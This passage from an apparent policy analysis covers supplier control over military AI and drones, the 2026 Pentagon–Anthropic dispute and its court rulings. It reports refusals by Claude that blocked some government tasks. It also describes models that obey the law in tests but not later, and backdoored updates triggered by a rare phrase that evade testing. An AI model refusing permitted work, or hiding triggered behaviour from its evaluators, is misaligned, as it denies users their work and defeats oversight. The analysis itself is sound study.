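Davidson and his co-authors also want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on how the AI was trained to behave. The switch would help if the weapons took part in a coup. But plotters who controlled it could ground the drones that might have stopped them, so the switch needs shared control at least as much as the weapons do.

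### Objections

Armies usually adopt new weapons slowly and test them first. Forethought agrees that armies will be cautious, but expects wars and competition to overcome that caution. The rapid spread of AI guidance on Ukraine's drones supports this, as does Hegseth's hurry to adopt new models. Slow adoption will probably give governments some years to prepare, but a war could greatly shorten that time.

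A more serious objection is that armies will mix people and machines for a long time. Drones can watch a street or kill the people in it, but they are poor at arresting ministers or running a tax office. Davidson replies that a small loyal force is enough if everyone else stays passive. Small forces have succeeded where soldiers expected others to accept the coup. American soldiers expect each other to defend the Constitution, so a general with 1,000 drones would first have to convince them that the rest of the army would accept it. He might do this by faking messages from other commanders, but the human soldiers would still be a major obstacle.

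This objection loses force as crews shrink, and the people who remain may not know what they are helping with.

Commanders have their own reason to distrust machines that judge legality. The enemy would try to exploit that judgement, for instance by painting hospital markings on an ammunition depot so that drones refused to attack it. A drone might also accept a false report that a building was empty and attack the people inside. Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can keep models obeying the law, because a model might obey it in tests and break it later. Forethought acknowledges that military AI is currently designed to follow instructions, and that its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal.

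One compromise would be for drones to refuse unlawful orders at home but leave legal judgements abroad to human operators. This would provide a check against coups and avoid many of the battlefield failures. But an army can bring its drones home from the front, and plotters would then try to change the location settings so that the drones kept following the rules for use abroad.

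## Whether a maker can reach the machine after delivery

Plotters would need access to a drone's software to change its location settings. The company that wrote the software may have easier access than anyone else, or it may have none once the drone has left the factory.

A supplier can keep up to five powers over a product it has sold. It may be able to see how the customer uses the product, for instance by reading the requests staff type into an AI model. It may be able to change how the product behaves, or switch it off. It can withhold updates, so that a drone still flies but falls behind the enemy's countermeasures. It can also withhold repair, by refusing to sell spare parts or fix faults that only its engineers understand.

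Switching a product off can stop an attack that is under way. Withholding updates or repairs usually takes weeks or months to have a serious effect, which gives a government time to negotiate or find someone else to do the work. Monitoring how customers use a product doesn't stop any use by itself, but a supplier that can't do this will struggle to enforce a usage policy because it has to learn of violations from others.

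### Four ways to deliver the software

The powers a maker keeps after delivery depend mostly on where the software runs. The maker can install a sealed model on the drone, so that the government can run the model but not alter it. It can hand over the model to run on servers the government controls. It can keep the model on its own cloud servers and let the government send requests. Or it can operate the whole service with its own staff and equipment, as SpaceX does with Starlink.

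| Arrangement | See use | Change behaviour | Switch off | Withhold updates | Withhold repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed model on the drone | Only from records the buyer sends back | Only through an update the buyer installs | No, unless the maker built in a switch or an expiring licence | Yes | Yes, for parts and faults only the maker can handle |
| Model on government-run servers | No, unless the government shares its records | Only through a new version the government installs | No, with the same exception | Yes | For faults in the model, but not in the servers |
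| Model on the supplier's cloud | Yes, as far as the contract allows | Yes, at any time | Yes, at once | Yes | Yes |
| Service the supplier operates | Yes, at least who connects and when | Yes, at any time | Yes, at once | Yes | Yes, since the supplier owns most of the equipment |

Suppose a battalion commander orders an attack with 30 drones on fuel trucks parked outside a village, and each drone carries a sealed guidance module. Each pilot flies towards the village, watching through the drone's camera, and clicks on a truck while the picture is still clear. The drone keeps flying at that truck after jamming breaks the link. The Kyiv Independent describes the targeting software on Ukraine's small drones as working this way. The module's maker affected the attack months earlier, when its engineers decided how the software should follow a shape against a dark treeline, but it does not know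 the attack is happening and cannot stop it.

Now suppose the battalion's staff use a general-purpose model on a supplier's cloud to divide the trucks among the drones and plan their routes. The request travels to the supplier's servers, where a filter may check it against the supplier's rules before the model receives it. The model may produce a plan or refuse, and another filter may check the plan before the staff receive it. The supplier could block the request at any of these points, on purpose or because a filter was badly tuned, and the staff might not be able to tell which.

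But the supplier loses its power over an attack once it has delivered the plan. After the drones take off, it has no more control over them than the maker of the guidance module does. Military staff could also have planned the attack without the supplier, in about an hour with a map.

### What a court found about Claude

The best public evidence about a model on a government's own systems concerns Claude, so it covers planning and intelligence work, not drones. It comes from an order that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies since March 2025. Anthropic gave the model to the department or to one of the department's main contractors and had no further part in running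 it.

Each copy of Claude Gov does not learn or change as people use it. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a copy after deployment, and it cannot read what military users type. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything.

The usage policy was therefore, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and no direct way to find out if an analyst had broken it. One of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation.

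Much of this account comes from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business and had a strong reason to play down the company's reach. But the Pentagon owned the systems and had just as strong a reason to contradict him. It offered no rebuttal, and its lawyers said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", so the finding is fairly solid.

The finding covers Anthropic but not the cloud companies that host Claude for the government. A company that owns the servers can usually turn them off, even if the model's developer can't. According to Particle News, government filings in March mentioned steps with cloud providers to block any changes that Anthropic tried to make alone. This suggests that officials thought the providers could control such changes. A ministry that wants to be sure nobody can switch off its model has to ask about the host as well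 as the developer.

### The fear of the next version

The Pentagon's original fears went well beyond the evidence. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. He also warned of "drift", meaning the model would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data.

Anthropic could use a backdoor in a deployed copy only if it had a way to send the copy a signal, and Lin's order notes that nothing in the government's record described one. A static model also doesn't drift, since no new data reaches it. It can still become less useful as the world changes, for instance when the enemy fields a vehicle that didn't exist when the developer trained the model, but an update would fix that.

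Michael repeated the shut-off warning in a declaration on 17 March, but in his next one, a week later, he discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin thought the shifting reasons suggested a pretext, but the later argument was much better, whatever the motive.

To change Claude, its developer has to train a new model and replace the old one entirely, because it can't patch the model the way a phone company patches a phone. Each replacement gives the developer another chance to decide how the model behaves. The department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests should catch a model that has become worse at reading maps, but they could easily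 miss one that a saboteur had trained to misbehave only after a rare phrase.

Many companies that sell information technology to the military pose the same danger. As Lin pointed out, they could slip unwanted functions into an update without anyone noticing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

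The Pentagon could avoid poisoned updates by keeping the version it had already tested, but it would give up the capabilities of newer versions. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. In his September opinion, which upheld a separate designation of Anthropic, he accepted that the company shapes Claude through training and not through a switch. He added that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

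The two courts ruled opposite ways on the designations, but their accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic can't reach the copy of its model that the Pentagon is running, but it has a great deal of influence over the next model the Pentagon will want. Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of release increases that influence.

How long an old copy stays useful depends on the job. A model from last year might still summarise reports perfectly well, but it could be nearly useless for hacking, as the British government's tests of OpenAI's models suggest.

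Holding a copy of the AI also doesn't give a government the right to improve it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual-property rights from its contractors before it can modify or upgrade their AI on its own. Without those rights, its engineers might have the model weights on their own machines and still need the developer's permission to retrain the model. The department published a guide to obtaining these rights in August 2025, less than five months before its dispute with Anthropic became public.

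### Why OpenAI prefers the cloud

OpenAI calls its limits "more enforceable" than Anthropic's because the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud. It says running its own filters there lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI could also terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, and a company that runs the service has a good chance of noticing a breach.

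This arrangement enforces a usage policy better than a promise that the supplier can't check. It also lets OpenAI alter what the model does during an operation and probably interrupt the service, which are the powers Michael feared Anthropic had. The Pentagon agreed to this arrangement in the same week that it called a shut-off by Anthropic an unacceptable danger, so it evidently trusted OpenAI more or had not thought the danger through.

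Microsoft has shown that a cloud supplier will sometimes cut off services to a military customer. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not read the customer's content. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not gather without breaking its privacy promises.

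So Microsoft could switch the service off but had promised not to look at what the customer stored there, and it acted only after journalists had investigated. By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. Intelligence sources said it did so within days of the article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian report as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A switch-off does much less harm to a customer that has had seven weeks' warning and can rent similar storage elsewhere.

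OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, meaning a model that runs on the device, and that the models it supplies under its cloud-only contract therefore can't power them. This is largely right for a drone that has to find targets while its communications are jammed. But a cloud model could also pick targets from satellite images and pass them to command software, which would send out drones with their own simple guidance. The targets could then be chosen without a person, even though no OpenAI model was on board the drones. The only safeguards against this would be the contract's wording, OpenAI's filters and its staff.

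Cloud servers also cannot control the drones that most need to operate on their own. A drone that relied on a remote server for each turn could not steer once jamming cut the link.

A firm that sells on-board software can't use filters and staff like OpenAI's to control it during a flight. If the firm wants to limit how an army uses its product, it has to build the limit in before delivery, for instance by preventing the software from locking on to anything outside a set area. The buyer could remove the limit if it can alter the code, but would otherwise have to accept it even when it was a mistake.

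### The F-35 and its missing switch

In March 2025, European newspapers asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many allies fly. President Trump had just paused military aid to Ukraine, and some governments wondered whether they might be next. The office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch" (EurAsian Times' *NO “Kill Switch” In F-35!*). Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that one was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said that Switzerland could use its weapons to defend itself without anyone's consent.

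These denials were probably true. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of an off switch, but argued that the United States doesn't need one. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security similarly told Breaking Defense that Washington can't take control of the jets remotely, but could cut off maintenance support and spare parts.

The software dependence is less obvious. Before a mission, crews load a data file describing enemy air defences, which the jet uses to plot the route where radar is least likely to detect it. The files pass through an American-controlled computer network and rely on work done in the United States. US policy bars most partner countries from testing this data independently outside the continental United States. According to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, Britain asked for its own laboratory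 to reprogram the files, and Washington refused in 2009.

Repair is just as centralised. Many of the jet's electronic components are sealed, and the customer has to send them back to designated facilities because nobody in its own country knows how to fix them. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, also kept important rights over technical data. A country that lost American support could keep some jets flying for a while by stripping parts from others, but the jets still flying would be easier to detect and shoot down.

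The Swiss ministry could be right that nobody can ground its jets immediately, even if TWZ is right that they would soon be much less useful. A government at war would care about both, though a short war might end before a lack of parts mattered.

Israel negotiated an exemption from most of this. It is the only foreign operator that can fly its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. After Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019 and never delivered jets that Turkey had already paid for. A supplier can withhold any weapon it hasn't yet delivered, which is simpler than disabling one afterwards.

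For most drones, withheld repair is a minor threat. A small one-way drone flies only once, so its owner depends more on new deliveries than on spare parts. A drone wingman or a large surveillance drone stays in service for years, so withheld repair could hurt its owner as much as it would an F-35 customer. The comparison with the F-35 is closer for data files, because even the cheapest drone that recognises its own targets needs someone to keep updating its data on what the enemy looks like.

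### How often Ukraine's drones need new software

The war in Ukraine suggests that an army can't install guidance software once and use it for ten years, so the maker may keep much of its influence after delivery. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often autonomy software alone needs updating. The nearest figure comes from a Breaking Defense report on an electronic-warfare conference, apparently held in late 2023, where Ukrainian and NATO experts said that the technology in both drones and jammers needs upgrading about every eight weeks. At that rate, a drone stored for a year would miss about six rounds of upgrades.

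Eight weeks may be too long for some parts. A Ukrainian officer told TechRadar that software, radio frequencies and navigation methods often need adjusting, and that equipment that works one month may soon need significant changes. Sergey Beskrestnov, a communications specialist, said that new firmware lets Mavic camera drones climb when they meet jamming so that the operator can recover them, and that some now last for months (112.ua).

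Much of this work concerns radios, and guidance software has sometimes changed slowly. The Kyiv Independent reported that the software for the last stretch of a flight had stayed fairly simple for over a year, and compared it to an ordinary camera's focus tracking. But CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that software that recognises targets needs continuous updates with real-world data, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys.

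Both reports can be right, because the two kinds of software do different jobs. A tracker follows whatever the pilot clicked on, whereas a recogniser has to identify a tank by its appearance and gets worse at it when the Russians hang a new kind of net over their tanks. An army that moves from tracking to recognition gains independence from the radio link but probably becomes more dependent on whoever retrains the software.

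Frequent updates restore much of the influence that a maker gives up at delivery. The maker decides how each new version behaves, and it can withhold the next one to get its way in a dispute over price or use. It may also regain some knowledge of how the army fights, because its engineers need recent combat footage to retrain a recogniser. A brigade that needs a new version within days will also test it less thoroughly than the Pentagon tests Claude, so it is more likely to miss a mistake or a backdoor.

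However, someone other than the maker can write the update. Ukrainian developers adapted the civilian programs ELRS and Betaflight into two widely used military programs, MILELRS for radio control and MILBETA for flight control, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*. The officer who spoke to TechRadar wants every unit to have its own drone laboratory. A unit with its own laboratory could change a frequency overnight without asking anyone.

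A unit would find a recogniser much harder to change, because retraining one takes labelled footage, computing power and access to the model. Units may also be losing the ability to alter their drones. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes a move since 2022 from off-the-shelf components to proprietary systems for communications, navigation and autonomy, which soldiers usually can't alter without the owner's help. If the owner of a recogniser stopped cooperating, the drones would still fly as well the next morning, but they would start to miss targets when the enemy changed its camouflage nets.

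## Who prevailed when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is probably the best-documented dispute between a military and an AI supplier. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, but Anthropic kept the two limits it had refused to drop. Each side got something it wanted, but neither made the other give way. Because the dispute concerned Claude, a general-purpose model, rather than a fielded drone force, it is better evidence of how a government treats a supplier that refuses its demands than of who controls a drone.

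### From agreement to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon does not seem to have minded these limits at first. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

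The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged polite emails and draft contract language for three months.

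Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. In her account, he said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure. The government has not disputed that account.

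He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February despite these contradictory threats.

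### The February directives

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and warned Anthropic to help during that time or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped cloud companies that serve the Pentagon from renting Anthropic the servers that run Claude, which might have ruined Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

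Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, the Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending all use of the model, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise it.

The paperwork for the designation came after the announcement. On Monday, 2 March, Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

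Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum, in which he had just called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. He may not have believed this, or he may have seen the designation as pressure that the department could lift once Anthropic signed. Neither explanation supports the government's claim that it feared sabotage.

### Michael's memorandum and Anthropic's answers

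Michael feared that Anthropic could tamper with Claude or switch it off. He also argued that the company had become more dangerous as the negotiations went on, because it had insisted on terms stricter than the law and claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He accused it of using the talks for publicity and becoming hostile in the press. He also objected to its leaders questioning a military use of Claude that he thought the existing contract clearly permitted.

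Michael did not explain the "approval role" in the memorandum. In a court declaration on 24 March, he traced it to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their red lines. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

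Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic could see an offer to grant exceptions as a concession, because without it the ban would have been absolute. But a company that decides on exceptions by phone does approve or reject some operations, and an officer under attack may not have time to wait for an executive. That gave the department good reason to reject the arrangement, but little reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage.

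The operation in question seems to have been the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael said only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies software to the department. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic submitted press reports saying it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the Maduro operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

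Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Asking was one of the few ways Anthropic could check on military users, but a question about a secret raid could easily sound like the start of a refusal, especially to an official already arguing with the company about its limits.

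The government's lawyers also pointed to an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On 9 March it filed one case in federal district court in California and another in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which Congress has made the only court that can review exclusions under the newer law.

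| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
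| Intended effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how it works | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

The older law is harder to apply to an American company that openly disagrees with the government, because its wording, an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, sounds like it means an enemy. The newer law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, which could be almost anyone. Both laws require the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

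### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Lin blocked both February directives and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. Her order did not require the department to use Claude, and left it free to switch to other suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask it to suspend her order during the appeal.

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Judge Lin said at a hearing on 30 July that the record had "gotten worse for the government". The government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department has to be able to trust their maker. Lin also asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer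 yes or no.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. In her view, § 3252 was meant for covert acts and hacks, and the government had given no concrete reason to expect either from Anthropic.

The government's own behaviour counted heavily against its claim to fear sabotage. Officials had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the military and had nearly signed a new contract with it. In April, White House officials also discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model.

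Lin's order also describes serious procedural failures. The law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees what milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent them did not discuss this. The department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead, so he was assessing the danger posed by Anthropic's refusal of his own terms.

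Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no constitutional power to issue his directive. The loss made little practical difference, because Lin ruled on other grounds against most of the agencies that had carried out the directive.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the department's AI supply in wartime. It acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", as the law firm Jones Walker noted.

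Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion on 25 September. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, reports that the ruling depended on Katsas reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, neither verb requires a bad motive, and both cover Anthropic's training of Claude to decline certain tasks, because Anthropic thereby controls the product and withholds some functions from the customer. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

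In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He thought a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

This reasoning has a gap. As Lin had found, the two disputed bans existed only in the contract. The trained restrictions that Katsas described include refusals to help make biological or chemical weapons, which the Pentagon was not asking for. Katsas's argument therefore depends on the possibility that Anthropic would train a later version to enforce its contract. Anthropic could have done so, but nothing in the record shows that it planned to.

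Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and thought it should cover only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the department openly what it would not allow. She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor that can enforce limits the department considers unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not rule on the free-speech claim.

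CCIA agrees with her, but it had joined a brief supporting Anthropic and represents companies that might face the same treatment. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Henderson's reading is probably the better one. If every openly declared limit counts as manipulation, then much ordinary licensed software is a supply chain risk, and the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost no meaning. But the majority has a reasonable answer. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the older law, which suggests that it wanted broader coverage. A commander whose software refuses a task also has the same problem whatever the company intended.

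The judges also disagreed about urgency. Katsas held that the department had to move quickly and so could notify Anthropic after excluding it. The department sent its supporting documents on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on 3 June. Lin had seen no urgency under the other law, because the department decides when to install a new version of Claude. The government's willingness to keep using the existing version for up to six months supports her view, although removing it overnight during a war might also have been dangerous.

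### Contract dispute or retaliation

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas thought it acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still given it the July 2025 agreement. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the talks failed.

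Lin used a similar timeline to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's limits had applied for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called the company a supply chain risk until the disagreement reached the newspapers.

The timing alone can't settle this, because Amodei's refusal on 26 February was both a business decision and a public criticism. The size of the penalty is better evidence. If the department had only needed different terms, it could have ended the agreement and removed Claude from its own systems. It didn't need the Treasury to stop using Claude, or its contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Michael had also given the company's behaviour in the press as one of his reasons.

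The refusal therefore probably explains the exclusion from military systems, and anger at the criticism explains why the government went so much further. If so, each court may have been roughly right about the measures it reviewed. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law's narrower definition.

### The restrictions now in force

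On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are few, and courts seldom grant such requests, but the dissent and the conflicting decision in California improve Anthropic's chances.

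The petition appears to have still been undecided in early December. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled either. Both sides had asked it to pause the government's appeal of Lin's March order until the D.C. Circuit decided its own case.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence contracts. Lin's ruling lets most civilian agencies use it again. Defence contractors can still buy from Anthropic for unrelated work, despite Hegseth's post.

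It is less clear whether a contractor may use Claude as a general tool to write code for a military system. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that the § 3252 designation did not forbid this, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley. But Lin set that designation aside, and the lawyers' assurance did not cover the one still in force.

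*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A small manufacturer might well drop them rather than pay for legal advice on every use of Claude. Hegseth could therefore get part of the boycott he had no authority to order.

### What each side could make the other do

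Exclusion was the government's most effective way to pressure Anthropic, but how much it hurt the company is unclear. Anthropic told Lin that the measures before her could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked the measures by then. The company could probably survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but a boycott by every firm that sells to the Pentagon would have been far more dangerous.

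Anthropic could refuse the terms, but it had no way to keep the department as a customer. Lin agreed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the department would not have to buy Claude again.

The government twice threatened to compel Anthropic but never tried to. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act on 24 February, and three days later Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic obstructed the phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to help with a transition, and no order under the Act followed. The legal doubts about using the Act this way therefore remain, and nobody found out whether Anthropic's engineers would have obeyed an order.

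Officials may have held back from compelling Anthropic because they had other suppliers, including OpenAI. The quarrel is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government depended on a single company. That government would have a much stronger reason to compel it, and more to lose if the company's staff resigned or worked slowly.

The dispute is also weak evidence of who would prevail in a confrontation during a battle. The Maduro operation went ahead, and the government never showed that Anthropic's two bans had stopped any military operation.

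### If the supplier had made drones

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could nevertheless affect drone makers, because the 2018 law covers hardware with embedded information technology, which includes most modern drones. A company might sell the army a guidance module that will not lock on to anything outside an agreed area, and explain this limit in the contract. Under Katsas's reading, a defense secretary could try to exclude the company as a supply chain risk because it had controlled how its product works to prevent some uses, even though it had hidden nothing. The secretary would still have to determine that the exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would do, but the court did not require Hegseth to examine every possible use of Claude before excluding it entirely.

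A drone maker would probably find it harder to refuse the Pentagon than Anthropic did. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses around the world, but a firm that makes strike drones may have only one large customer and no civilian market. The threat of exclusion alone might make it remove a limit, or never propose one.

Exclusion would also hurt the army if the module was the best one available, because soldiers would have to use a worse one or wait for a replacement. Designating the manufacturer a risk would not change the code in drones already in storage, so they would keep the limit until someone rewrote or replaced their software.

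## How easily armed forces and police can change suppliers

An army that has just excluded a supplier needs the code, the legal right to change it, and people who understand it to rewrite the software in its stored drones. If it lacks any of these, it may have to go back to that supplier. A buyer depends on a supplier when it cannot replace, repair or alter a product without the company that made it. It can do most to avoid this dependence before signing the contract, while several firms are still competing for the order.

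### What ties a buyer to its supplier

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and convert it into machine code for the drone's processor. Many suppliers deliver only the machine code. An army can copy this onto more drones, but its engineers would have to work backwards to find out what it does, and might need months to make a change that the supplier could make in an afternoon. Companies that train AI models often keep the model or its training data secret too, as Business Law Today explains.

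Pentagon contracts usually cover the data that soldiers need to operate, maintain and install equipment, but not the right to upgrade it. The original maker then tends to get the upgrade work, because rivals are not allowed to use its designs.

The US Air Force wanted its own depots to be able to do essential maintenance on the C-17 transport plane in a national emergency, but it had not bought the rights to the technical data, and some subcontractors declined to supply it. The Government Accountability Office described this case in 2006, along with similar ones involving the F-22 fighter and other equipment, and advised the Pentagon to secure these rights early, when it has the most leverage. Once an air force has bought 200 aircraft and trained crews to fly them, the maker can charge almost any price for the data.

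The Pentagon's August 2025 guide to rights in AI systems lists "sustainment without contractor dependence or vendor lock" among its possible objectives. The guide mentions retraining nine times in fifteen pages, by Business Law Today's count, but doesn't specify who would do it. The right to retrain models would do the most to make the Pentagon independent of its suppliers, but it is also one of the rights most likely to drive them away, because retraining can change what a model is for. A developer might sell a model for aerial reconnaissance and later discover that the Pentagon had retrained it to pick targets for an armed drone. A developer that foresees this may refuse the licence, charge much more for it or not bid at all.

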